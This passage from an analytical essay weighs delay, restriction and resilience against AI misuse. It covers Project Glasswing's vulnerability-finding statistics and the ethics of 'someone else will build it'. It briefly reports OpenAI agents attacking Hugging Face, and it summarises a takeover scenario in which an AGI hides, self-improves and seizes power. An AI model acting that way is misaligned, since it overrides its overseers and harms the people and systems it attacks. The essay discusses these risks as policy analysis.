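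A closed developer therefore has the strongest case for a strict filter when the filter covers abilities that no open model has yet. Once an equivalent model without safeguards is available, the developer has more reason to relax the filter, at least for defenders whose identity it has checked. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that security teams have their own vetted model ready for work that hosted models refuse. Commey also suggests an emergency mode in which a provider would lift restrictions for identified responders and record everything they do.

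Developers could also separate dangerous knowledge within the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store sensitive knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off. A company could then give trusted defenders the full model and everyone else a version without the sensitive modules. It might even publish the reduced version and keep the modules private. The experiments covered models of up to 5 billion parameters, so it is too early to say whether this would work in frontier models, or for a skill as closely tied to ordinary programming as hacking.

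## What can be done with a few months of delay?

The value of delay depends mostly on when defenders start work. Keeping a hacking model private for four months helps the operators of a power grid only if somebody spends those months repairing the grid's systems.

### Exposure

Society is exposed to a dangerous capability from the time attackers get it until defences against it are ready, or not at all if the defences come first. Suppose grid operators start building defences when the capability appears at the frontier, and need ten months. If attackers get it after four months, the grid is exposed for six. If restraint delays attackers by another three months, the grid is exposed for only three. Each month of delay removes a month of exposure until the defences are ready, after which more delay has no further benefit against this particular threat.

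If the operators do nothing until the first attack, which comes as soon as attackers have the capability, then d is a + 10 and the exposure lasts ten months however long the delay was. The delay gives people a few more months without attacks, but the same attacks follow, so the futility argument is close to right in this case.

In most real cases, some operators start at once and others wait for an attack. If 60% start at once, a three-month delay removes an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months of exposure per operator. Persuading the other 40% to start early would help them far more than any plausible delay.

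### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She prefers using this buffer to trying to keep the capability from terrorists permanently, which gets harder every year as the capability gets cheaper.

She is also impatient with opponents of restriction who think it is enough to show that a ban would be draconian and ineffective, because showing this does nothing to prevent the attacks the ban was meant to stop.

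Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new frontier models private for a while, which makes *a* later. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities more precisely, for example by testing how much their models help people with steps towards a biological weapon. A forecast lets defenders start sooner, which makes *d* earlier. Each month gained either way shortens the exposure by a month. Forecasting also doesn't restrict honest users.

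For cybersecurity, her examples of how to use the time include:

- teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and helping them change their practices;
- building the newest models' skills into widely used defensive software before attackers have them;
- planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

For biology she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch. Several require no AI.

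Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial with novices suggests OpenAI's warning may have been early. That is not a serious problem, since most of the preparations would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

She acknowledges that adaptation may fail. Infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer for that capability. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

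Toner is even less hopeful about loss of control. Societies have often adapted to new tools in the hands of bad actors, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. Misuse by outsiders spreads as a capability spreads, whereas a developer could lose control of a system on the day it first runs, before anyone else has had time to prepare. A buffer between the frontier and everyone else is therefore little help against loss of control.

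Some of the dispute over restriction may be a misunderstanding. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want to delay open releases by only a year or two so that defenders can prepare. That is close to her own position.

### Where society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options more systematically. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three.

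The table applies their framework to an attack on infrastructure. The middle column links it to the formula for expected harm (attackers × chance of success × damage).

| Intervention | What it reduces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The number of people who try | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better detection of intruders |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing information |
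| Remedy | The damage from a success | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation |

These effects multiply. If each of the three interventions cuts its own factor by 30%, which doesn't require any of them to be very effective, the expected harm falls to 34% of what it was (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Remedies also help when defences are late, because they make each month of exposure less harmful even though they don't shorten it.

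Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly spotting risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with road safety. Road deaths rose as cars spread, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The comparison is good evidence that adaptation can work without restricting who may have a technology. But adapting took decades, and many people died in the meantime.

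### Resilience or restriction?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put resilience ahead of extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They are responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify such restrictions. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people not responsible for it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

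Kapoor and Narayanan object partly on practical grounds. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because weapons need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, though supporters of an international halt would say advanced chips are one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and that these controls would grow with every advance.

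Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that well-designed evaluations before release could give defenders more time. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that preparation is urgent, whereas the futility argument treats such a short delay as worthless.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent. These are programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and know their own systems better than outsiders do. The precedent is weaker for AI models that can also turn a flaw into a working attack and carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall a period in the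 early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

They also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the executive can do it alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it also exposes a problem with their proposal, since a government that struggles to organise resilience in ordinary times is unlikely to finish the job in a few months. Anyone who favours resilience therefore has reason to want as much time as modest restrictions can provide.

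### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can try to make better use of the time by giving some defenders a model before its public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes a formula for the chance that this works. Suppose the chosen defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the private window lasts τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes is

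μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before it does. With the paper's illustrative rate for well-resourced attackers (λ = 0.95), the results are:

| Window | Defenders take 12 months on average (μ = 1) | 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 2.4 months (μ = 5) |
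|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14% | 32% | 53% |
| 4 months | 25% | 50% | 72% |
| 8 months | 37% | 65% | 82% |
| 12 months | 44% | 70% | 84% |
| No limit | 51% | 72% | 84% |

In the middle column, a four-month window gives defenders a 50% chance of success. Tripling the window raises that to 70%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 72%. A developer may therefore gain more by paying for engineers than by postponing the release again. Very slow defenders gain little from any window. In one of the paper's examples, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a year gives them an 11% chance, and even an unlimited delay would hardly improve it.

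Low-resource attackers mostly cannot find a substitute and have to wait for the public release. If λ is zero, a four-month window gives a 57% chance at μ = 2.5 and a 28% chance at μ = 1.

Like the rest of the paper's model, the formula assumes that the time defenders need varies widely. If every defender needed exactly 4.8 months, none would finish within a four-month window, and the formula would count them all as complete failures even though each would be exposed for less than a month. The formula also describes a single representative deployment, and leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients who leak the model.

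The practical advice in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* still holds despite these problems. The paper recommends tying the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because the number of months that have passed doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test so far of giving defenders early access began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could detect and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected defenders access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

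The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a broader programme with three levels of access for verified security teams.

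*Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners.

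Anthropic did not say how many of those 129,000 the partners had fixed. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can fix its own software without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot judge most of the project's effect.

**What happened in open-source software.** The public record is better for open-source projects, which Anthropic scanned itself. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

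| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

After almost seven months, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. They had patched 421 by early September and fixed just under four a day after that. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 would take a little over three years. This projection is rough because some unreviewed reports will be false alarms and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

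Fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Customers of a new Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Projects can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but a project short of maintainers may need money for people more than it needs the model.

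**How long fixes took to reach users.** Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and six out of seven reported serious flaws were unpatched at the time. A patch protects users only once they install it, so finders conventionally wait around 45 days after a patch before publishing details. The dashboard stops counting when a maintainer releases the fix, and includes a warning that the fix may not be widely installed. The public record therefore leaves out the time users take to install fixes, which is probably the longest part of the delay.

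**What critics say.** In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Garrity's earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and software maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

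KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of this critique but argues that part of it misreads Anthropic's figures. For instance, the ledger lists only some of the findings and leaves out the partners' own repairs. The dashboard's 629 is probably the better count of fixes, although Anthropic has not fully explained why its two records differ.

VulnCheck also found evidence of real attacks on only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the useful ones in time, so we can't infer much from this about whether the head start worked.

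Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without giving details. If he is right, attackers may already have had adequate substitutes in April, which would make the head start shorter than it looked. The duplicates support his view, since other people were finding some of the same flaws. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, so it was probably ahead at carrying out attacks even if other models could find many of the flaws.

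There is no exact date when open models caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench suggests that an open model came close after about four months. If Epoch AI's longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have been expected to match it in October or early November.

The window therefore lasted four to seven months, or perhaps a little longer. Large companies had time to repair much of their own software, and judging by Mozilla's figures, at least some did. Most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed near the end of the window. A few more months would have helped maintainers somewhat, but additional maintainers would have gotten the flaws fixed sooner.

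In July, the White House announced a possible remedy called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It receives reports of flaws found with the help of AI, verifies and ranks them, and sends them to the government and infrastructure operators who need to act. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the flaws Gold Eagle passes on.

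### Software and biology

A short delay is useful for securing software because a company can write a fix in days, test it with the same model that found the flaw, and send it to every user at almost no cost. Biological defences are physical and take much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, a record, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A vaccine that works against many pathogens is still a research project. Stockpiles need factories, warehouses and budgets that governments renew every year.

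The exposure calculation suggests that a few months of delay are useful in biology too. Suppose attackers get a capability after four months. A software defence that takes five months leaves one month of exposure, and a biological defence that takes 36 months leaves 32. If restraint adds another four months, the software exposure falls by one month, to zero, and the biological exposure falls by four, to 28. If a month of exposure to engineered pandemics is also more dangerous than a month of exposure to hackers, delay is more useful in biology, even though it solves a much smaller part of the problem.

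This holds only if somebody is building the biological defences. It means that delay alone will not be enough, and that the quicker measures should come first. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make the physical steps of an attack harder now, by having companies screen DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Screening should be quicker to introduce than a new vaccine because the technique already exists, though a law requiring it could take years to pass.

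### Systems that nobody patches

Even in software, some systems never get the fix. A hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer has closed, or a water company may be afraid to update the computer that controls its pumps. The open models that can attack these systems will remain available. For such a system, d never arrives, and the futility argument is correct that delay only postpones the danger.

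How much this matters depends on how many such systems there are. Suppose a tenth of vulnerable systems never get a fix, and the number of others still unpatched halves every three months. If attackers get the capability immediately, every system is still vulnerable. If they get it after four months, 46% are, after eight months 24%, and after a year 16%. The first four months of delay protect more than half the systems, while the last four months of that year protect only about 8%. The tenth that never get a fix are a reason not to expect much from a very long delay, but they don't make the first few months less valuable.

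Attackers will look for the systems that remain vulnerable, and patches can help them, because a patch shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 produced its working attacks on Firefox this way. A flood of new patches may therefore put people who update slowly in more danger. Anthropic recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. Operators can also disconnect machines they cannot repair, or keep spare equipment ready for when one fails.

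An old hacking model becomes less dangerous as people replace the software it can attack. In biology, the danger falls much more slowly, if at all. Advice on making a known pathogen will be as useful in ten years as it is now, unless by then the attacker can't buy the materials or most people are immune.

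## Is safety work pointless if others go ahead?

People who think others will go ahead regardless are unlikely to hold anything back or to make good use of a few months of delay. People can use this reasoning to excuse almost anything, and philosophers were examining it long before anyone applied it to AI.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The main example in the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation) is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer too, and most people would not accept this excuse from them. But the argument is hard to refute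 for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

A related excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. People often make it because a real benefit looks worthless beside a huge problem, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, calls a size illusion. For example, delaying a dangerous model by one day sounds pointless, but it would save about 270 lives if the model would kill 100,000 people a year in expectation, as estimated in the essay on open-weight models.

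Some effects are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every villager's bowl instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that if 100 similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person who acted has caused a hundredth of it. Likewise, if ten companies each take a week of preparation away from defenders, each company's week counts as part of the harm.

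This doesn't answer the weapons scientist, because the total harm is the same whoever does the work. Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" If one country disarms because every country should, and the others keep their weapons, it may be destroyed.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas if the scientist had taken the job, the rejected applicants would merely have complained about the job market. The scientist can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting.

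The replacement is also rarely certain or identical. Suppose a project would do harm H if I took it on. If I refuse, somebody else takes it on with probability r and does s times as much harm. By refusing, I avert

H × (1 − r × s).

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is exactly right only if r × s = 1, where r is the probability that someone replaces me and s is the harm they would do relative to mine. This is true, for instance, if an identical replacement is certain. If r is 90% and the replacement would do 80% as much harm as I would, refusing reduces the expected harm by 28%. But if r is still 90% and the replacement would do 20% more harm than I would, refusing increases the expected harm by 8%.

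### Is it wrong to take part anyway?

Some people think taking part in something terrible is wrong even if refusing changes nothing. Glover calls a version of this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. He contrasts it with a strict concern for consequences, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. Williams thinks the visitor should perhaps accept, but he doesn't think this is obvious, because people who treat their deepest moral feelings as mere discomfort lose part of their integrity.

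Glover replies that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. He also thinks we may admire someone's character and still believe they chose wrongly. His reply is strong in Williams's example, where 19 more people die if the person refuses. It is much weaker when an identical replacement is certain to step in, because then the refusal harms nobody else.

Another objection to taking part is that it may be unfair. Glover thinks that someone who stops pushing a stalled car wrongs the others, because they have to push harder, but that someone who skips an election their side will win anyway burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) answers that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. A developer that keeps building while relying on its rivals' restraint could therefore be criticized as unfair, whether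 or not it changed the outcome.

### How inevitability can make itself true

Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's act influences others, whose acts influence still more people. In a run on a currency, each sale weakens confidence and prompts further sales. Nobody can say in advance which sale will start the run, so it is hard to dismiss any single sale as irrelevant.

The belief that everyone will keep racing can spread in the same way. As in the two-player game, developers who fear losing control may all hold back if they expect restraint and all race if they don't, and either way their expectations seem to be correct. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the belief that nobody else will slow down can be self-fulfilling for the same reason. But it only affects developers whose choices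 depend on what they expect others to do, since a developer determined to win will race regardless.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, challenged this belief when he resigned in September 2026. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

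### The careful company

Developers who say that others will build powerful AI anyway usually add that those others would be more dangerous. In the notation above, they claim that s is greater than 1. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In his November essay, he added that a company run on Anthropic's principles could make AI less risky overall than it would be without the company.

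A new developer can add to the total risk even if it is more careful than its rivals. In the earlier example, four developers each had a 10% chance of losing control of a system, which made the chance of at least one disaster 34%. Adding a fifth with only a 5% chance raises it to 38%. To reduce the total, the careful developer has to replace a careless one or make its rivals safer. Here it would have to lower each rival's risk from 10% to below about 8.8%, which seems possible.

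Amodei says Anthropic makes its rivals safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which they copy its published safety methods and compete with its practices. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay by CA23 (2026), agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But it predicts that the company will have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters most.

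Believing that you are more careful than your rivals can also make you less careful. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this happening there. If the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

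Glover noticed a similar danger for his scientist, who might take the weapons job in order to work slowly and hold the research back. He warns that the deception this requires can spread to the rest of a person's life. An AI company that openly competes doesn't need to deceive anyone, but it must keep acting differently from the company it claims to be better than. If it drops its precautions to keep up, s falls towards 1 and it loses its excuse. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West explains that Anthropic promised in its original scaling policy to stop building if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

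On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and it condemns the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories, including the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, campaigners for a pause, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

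According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and it doesn't claim that the world would be safer without Anthropic. Someone could sign it and still think Anthropic is the best of the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026) allows for this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". The statement disputes whether Anthropic is careful enough to deserve the trust it asks for.

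Nate Soares, another signatory, says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so also has a duty to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*" (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res, 2026). Amodei would say that his proposed legislation is an attempt to do that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that outside monitors are a weak check unless a government enforces their role.

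The careful-company argument can therefore justify taking part, but only for a company that behaves better than its likely replacement would and tries to end the race it uses as an excuse.

### Which safety measures need other people's cooperation?

Even if nobody else holds back, safety measures differ greatly in how much they can achieve.

| Measure | What it does if others go ahead | What limits it |
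|---|---|---|
| Defences, such as software patches | Protect people whichever model an attacker uses | The defenders' money and speed |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Warn of what other models may soon do | Whether anyone publishes and acts on the results |
| Securing model weights | Slows theft | A rival may publish an equivalent model |
| Alignment methods | Make the inventor's own systems safer | Other developers have to adopt them |
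| Refusing to build | Removes one source of dangerous systems | Rivals are affected only if they slow down or follow |

Defences are the kind of safety work that depends least on what rival developers do. Patching a power grid's software protects it equally well whether someone plans an attack with an open Chinese model or a closed American one.

Tests and incident reports are almost as robust, because similar models tend to fail in similar ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. Less severe incidents had already occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Companies that have stopped building models and governments that have never built one can still use a warning like this.

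The benefit of an alignment method depends much more on what others do. Suppose one of five developers, each with a 10% risk as before, invents a method that halves that risk. If only that developer uses the method, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 41% to 38%. If three of the five use it, the chance is 31%, and if all five do, 23%. Publishing the method can therefore reduce the overall risk more than five times as much as keeping it secret.

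Publishing a safety method is not enough if the method is expensive to use. A developer in a close race is more likely to adopt a method that takes 1% of its computing power, roughly what filtering dangerous training data took, than one that doubles its costs. Research that makes alignment cheaper is therefore especially valuable when cooperation is poor. Some alignment methods also speed up the race by making models more useful, so some caution about what to publish is warranted.

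### If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?

Even if every developer adopted a perfect alignment method, someone would still have to decide what the aligned systems should do. The forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this could end badly. Its argument has three main premises:

1. The first AGIs will obey the people who control them. This is probably easier to achieve than making them act for humanity as a whole, and the people in charge will like having the power.
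2. Nobody will use an early AGI to stop others from building more. Doing so would require sabotage and extensive surveillance, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
3. Once many people have an AGI that can improve itself, whoever attacks first will probably win, because destroying things by surprise is easier than protecting them.

The essay concludes that AGIs would spread until somebody told one to hide, improve itself and take over. The risk depends heavily on how many people control one. If each person has an independent 1% chance of giving that order in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five people and 63% with a hundred. Over ten years, the chance with five people rises to 39%, which fits the author's view that the world could survive a handful of such systems for a time but not indefinitely.

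One commenter argues that the second and third premises conflict, because if the first attack can decisively defeat everyone else, the first AGI could also have stopped the others from spreading. The author replies that such an act could be possible but so bloody that responsible people put it off until someone worse does it. That removes the outright contradiction, but the argument still works only if prevention is hard enough to deter the first owners and attack is easy enough to tempt a later one.

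Other commenters doubt that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Another expects every owner's AI to warn that a fight would be disastrous and suggest ways to cooperate, but this would help only owners who listen. The author found none of the suggestions workable and hopes instead that the first people to work with a superhuman system will be frightened enough to agree on a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits.

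The argument is a good reason not to expect alignment research to solve everything, but it doesn't make that research pointless. If AGIs were unaligned, their owners would still have many of the same conflicts, and the systems might also turn on them. The argument also makes restraint more important, because whether a handful of people or millions control such systems depends partly on whether developers publish the weights. One commenter notes that anyone can cheaply retrain an open model with good values to simply obey.

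### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work may be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

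1. AI will at some point fail badly, which the paper defines as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

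A small calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a failure would do 1 unit of damage in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, after which somebody finds a permanent solution. If the chance of a first failure is p in each year without an earlier one, the expected damage is

p + 2p(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p)².

If the yearly risk of failure, p, is 80%, the expected damage is about 1.25 units. A safety measure that lowers p to 60% raises the expected damage to 1.46, because more failures happen late, when they do more damage. Lowering p to 10% reduces it to 0.60. In this example, safety work increases the expected damage unless it brings the yearly risk below about 27%. If there is never a permanent solution and damage keeps doubling, lowering p from 80% to 60% raises the expected damage from 1.33 units to 3, and at 50% or below it is infinite.

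An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety takes great precision, while causing damage takes almost none. Even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be. These are good reasons to expect some failures if AI keeps getting more powerful forever. They are weaker if the dangerous period ends, because safety efforts can then help without being near-perfect, as in the example with a 10% yearly risk.

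Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary ways of preparing for an AI failure, such as antiviral drugs, unless they encourage faster AI development. They also accept that, in the climbing analogy, fixing handles to the mountain might be a great idea, because the handles would both prevent falls and slow the climber if she fell. For similar reasons, their argument does not apply to most of the defences in the table above. It applies mainly to safety work that lets a developer build and sell more powerful systems while leaving a serious failure likely.

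Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but answer that nobody can be sure what would follow a first AI failure. They add that a technology that seems safe attracts money and may reach a final catastrophe sooner. Critics who accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors have a similar worry.

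The argument also treats AI as a single climber. If several companies are developing AI and one leaves its system unsafe so that it fails early, the others will continue unless the failure frightens them into stopping. Smaller accidents can have the same effect with much less harm. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it doesn't count as a failure in the paper's sense, but it helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down.

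The choice between giving the doomed climber chalk and refusing it leaves out the best option, which is to talk her down. Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone who takes their conclusion seriously might favour a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Their argument therefore doesn't support a developer who cites its rivals as a reason to keep developing powerful AI.
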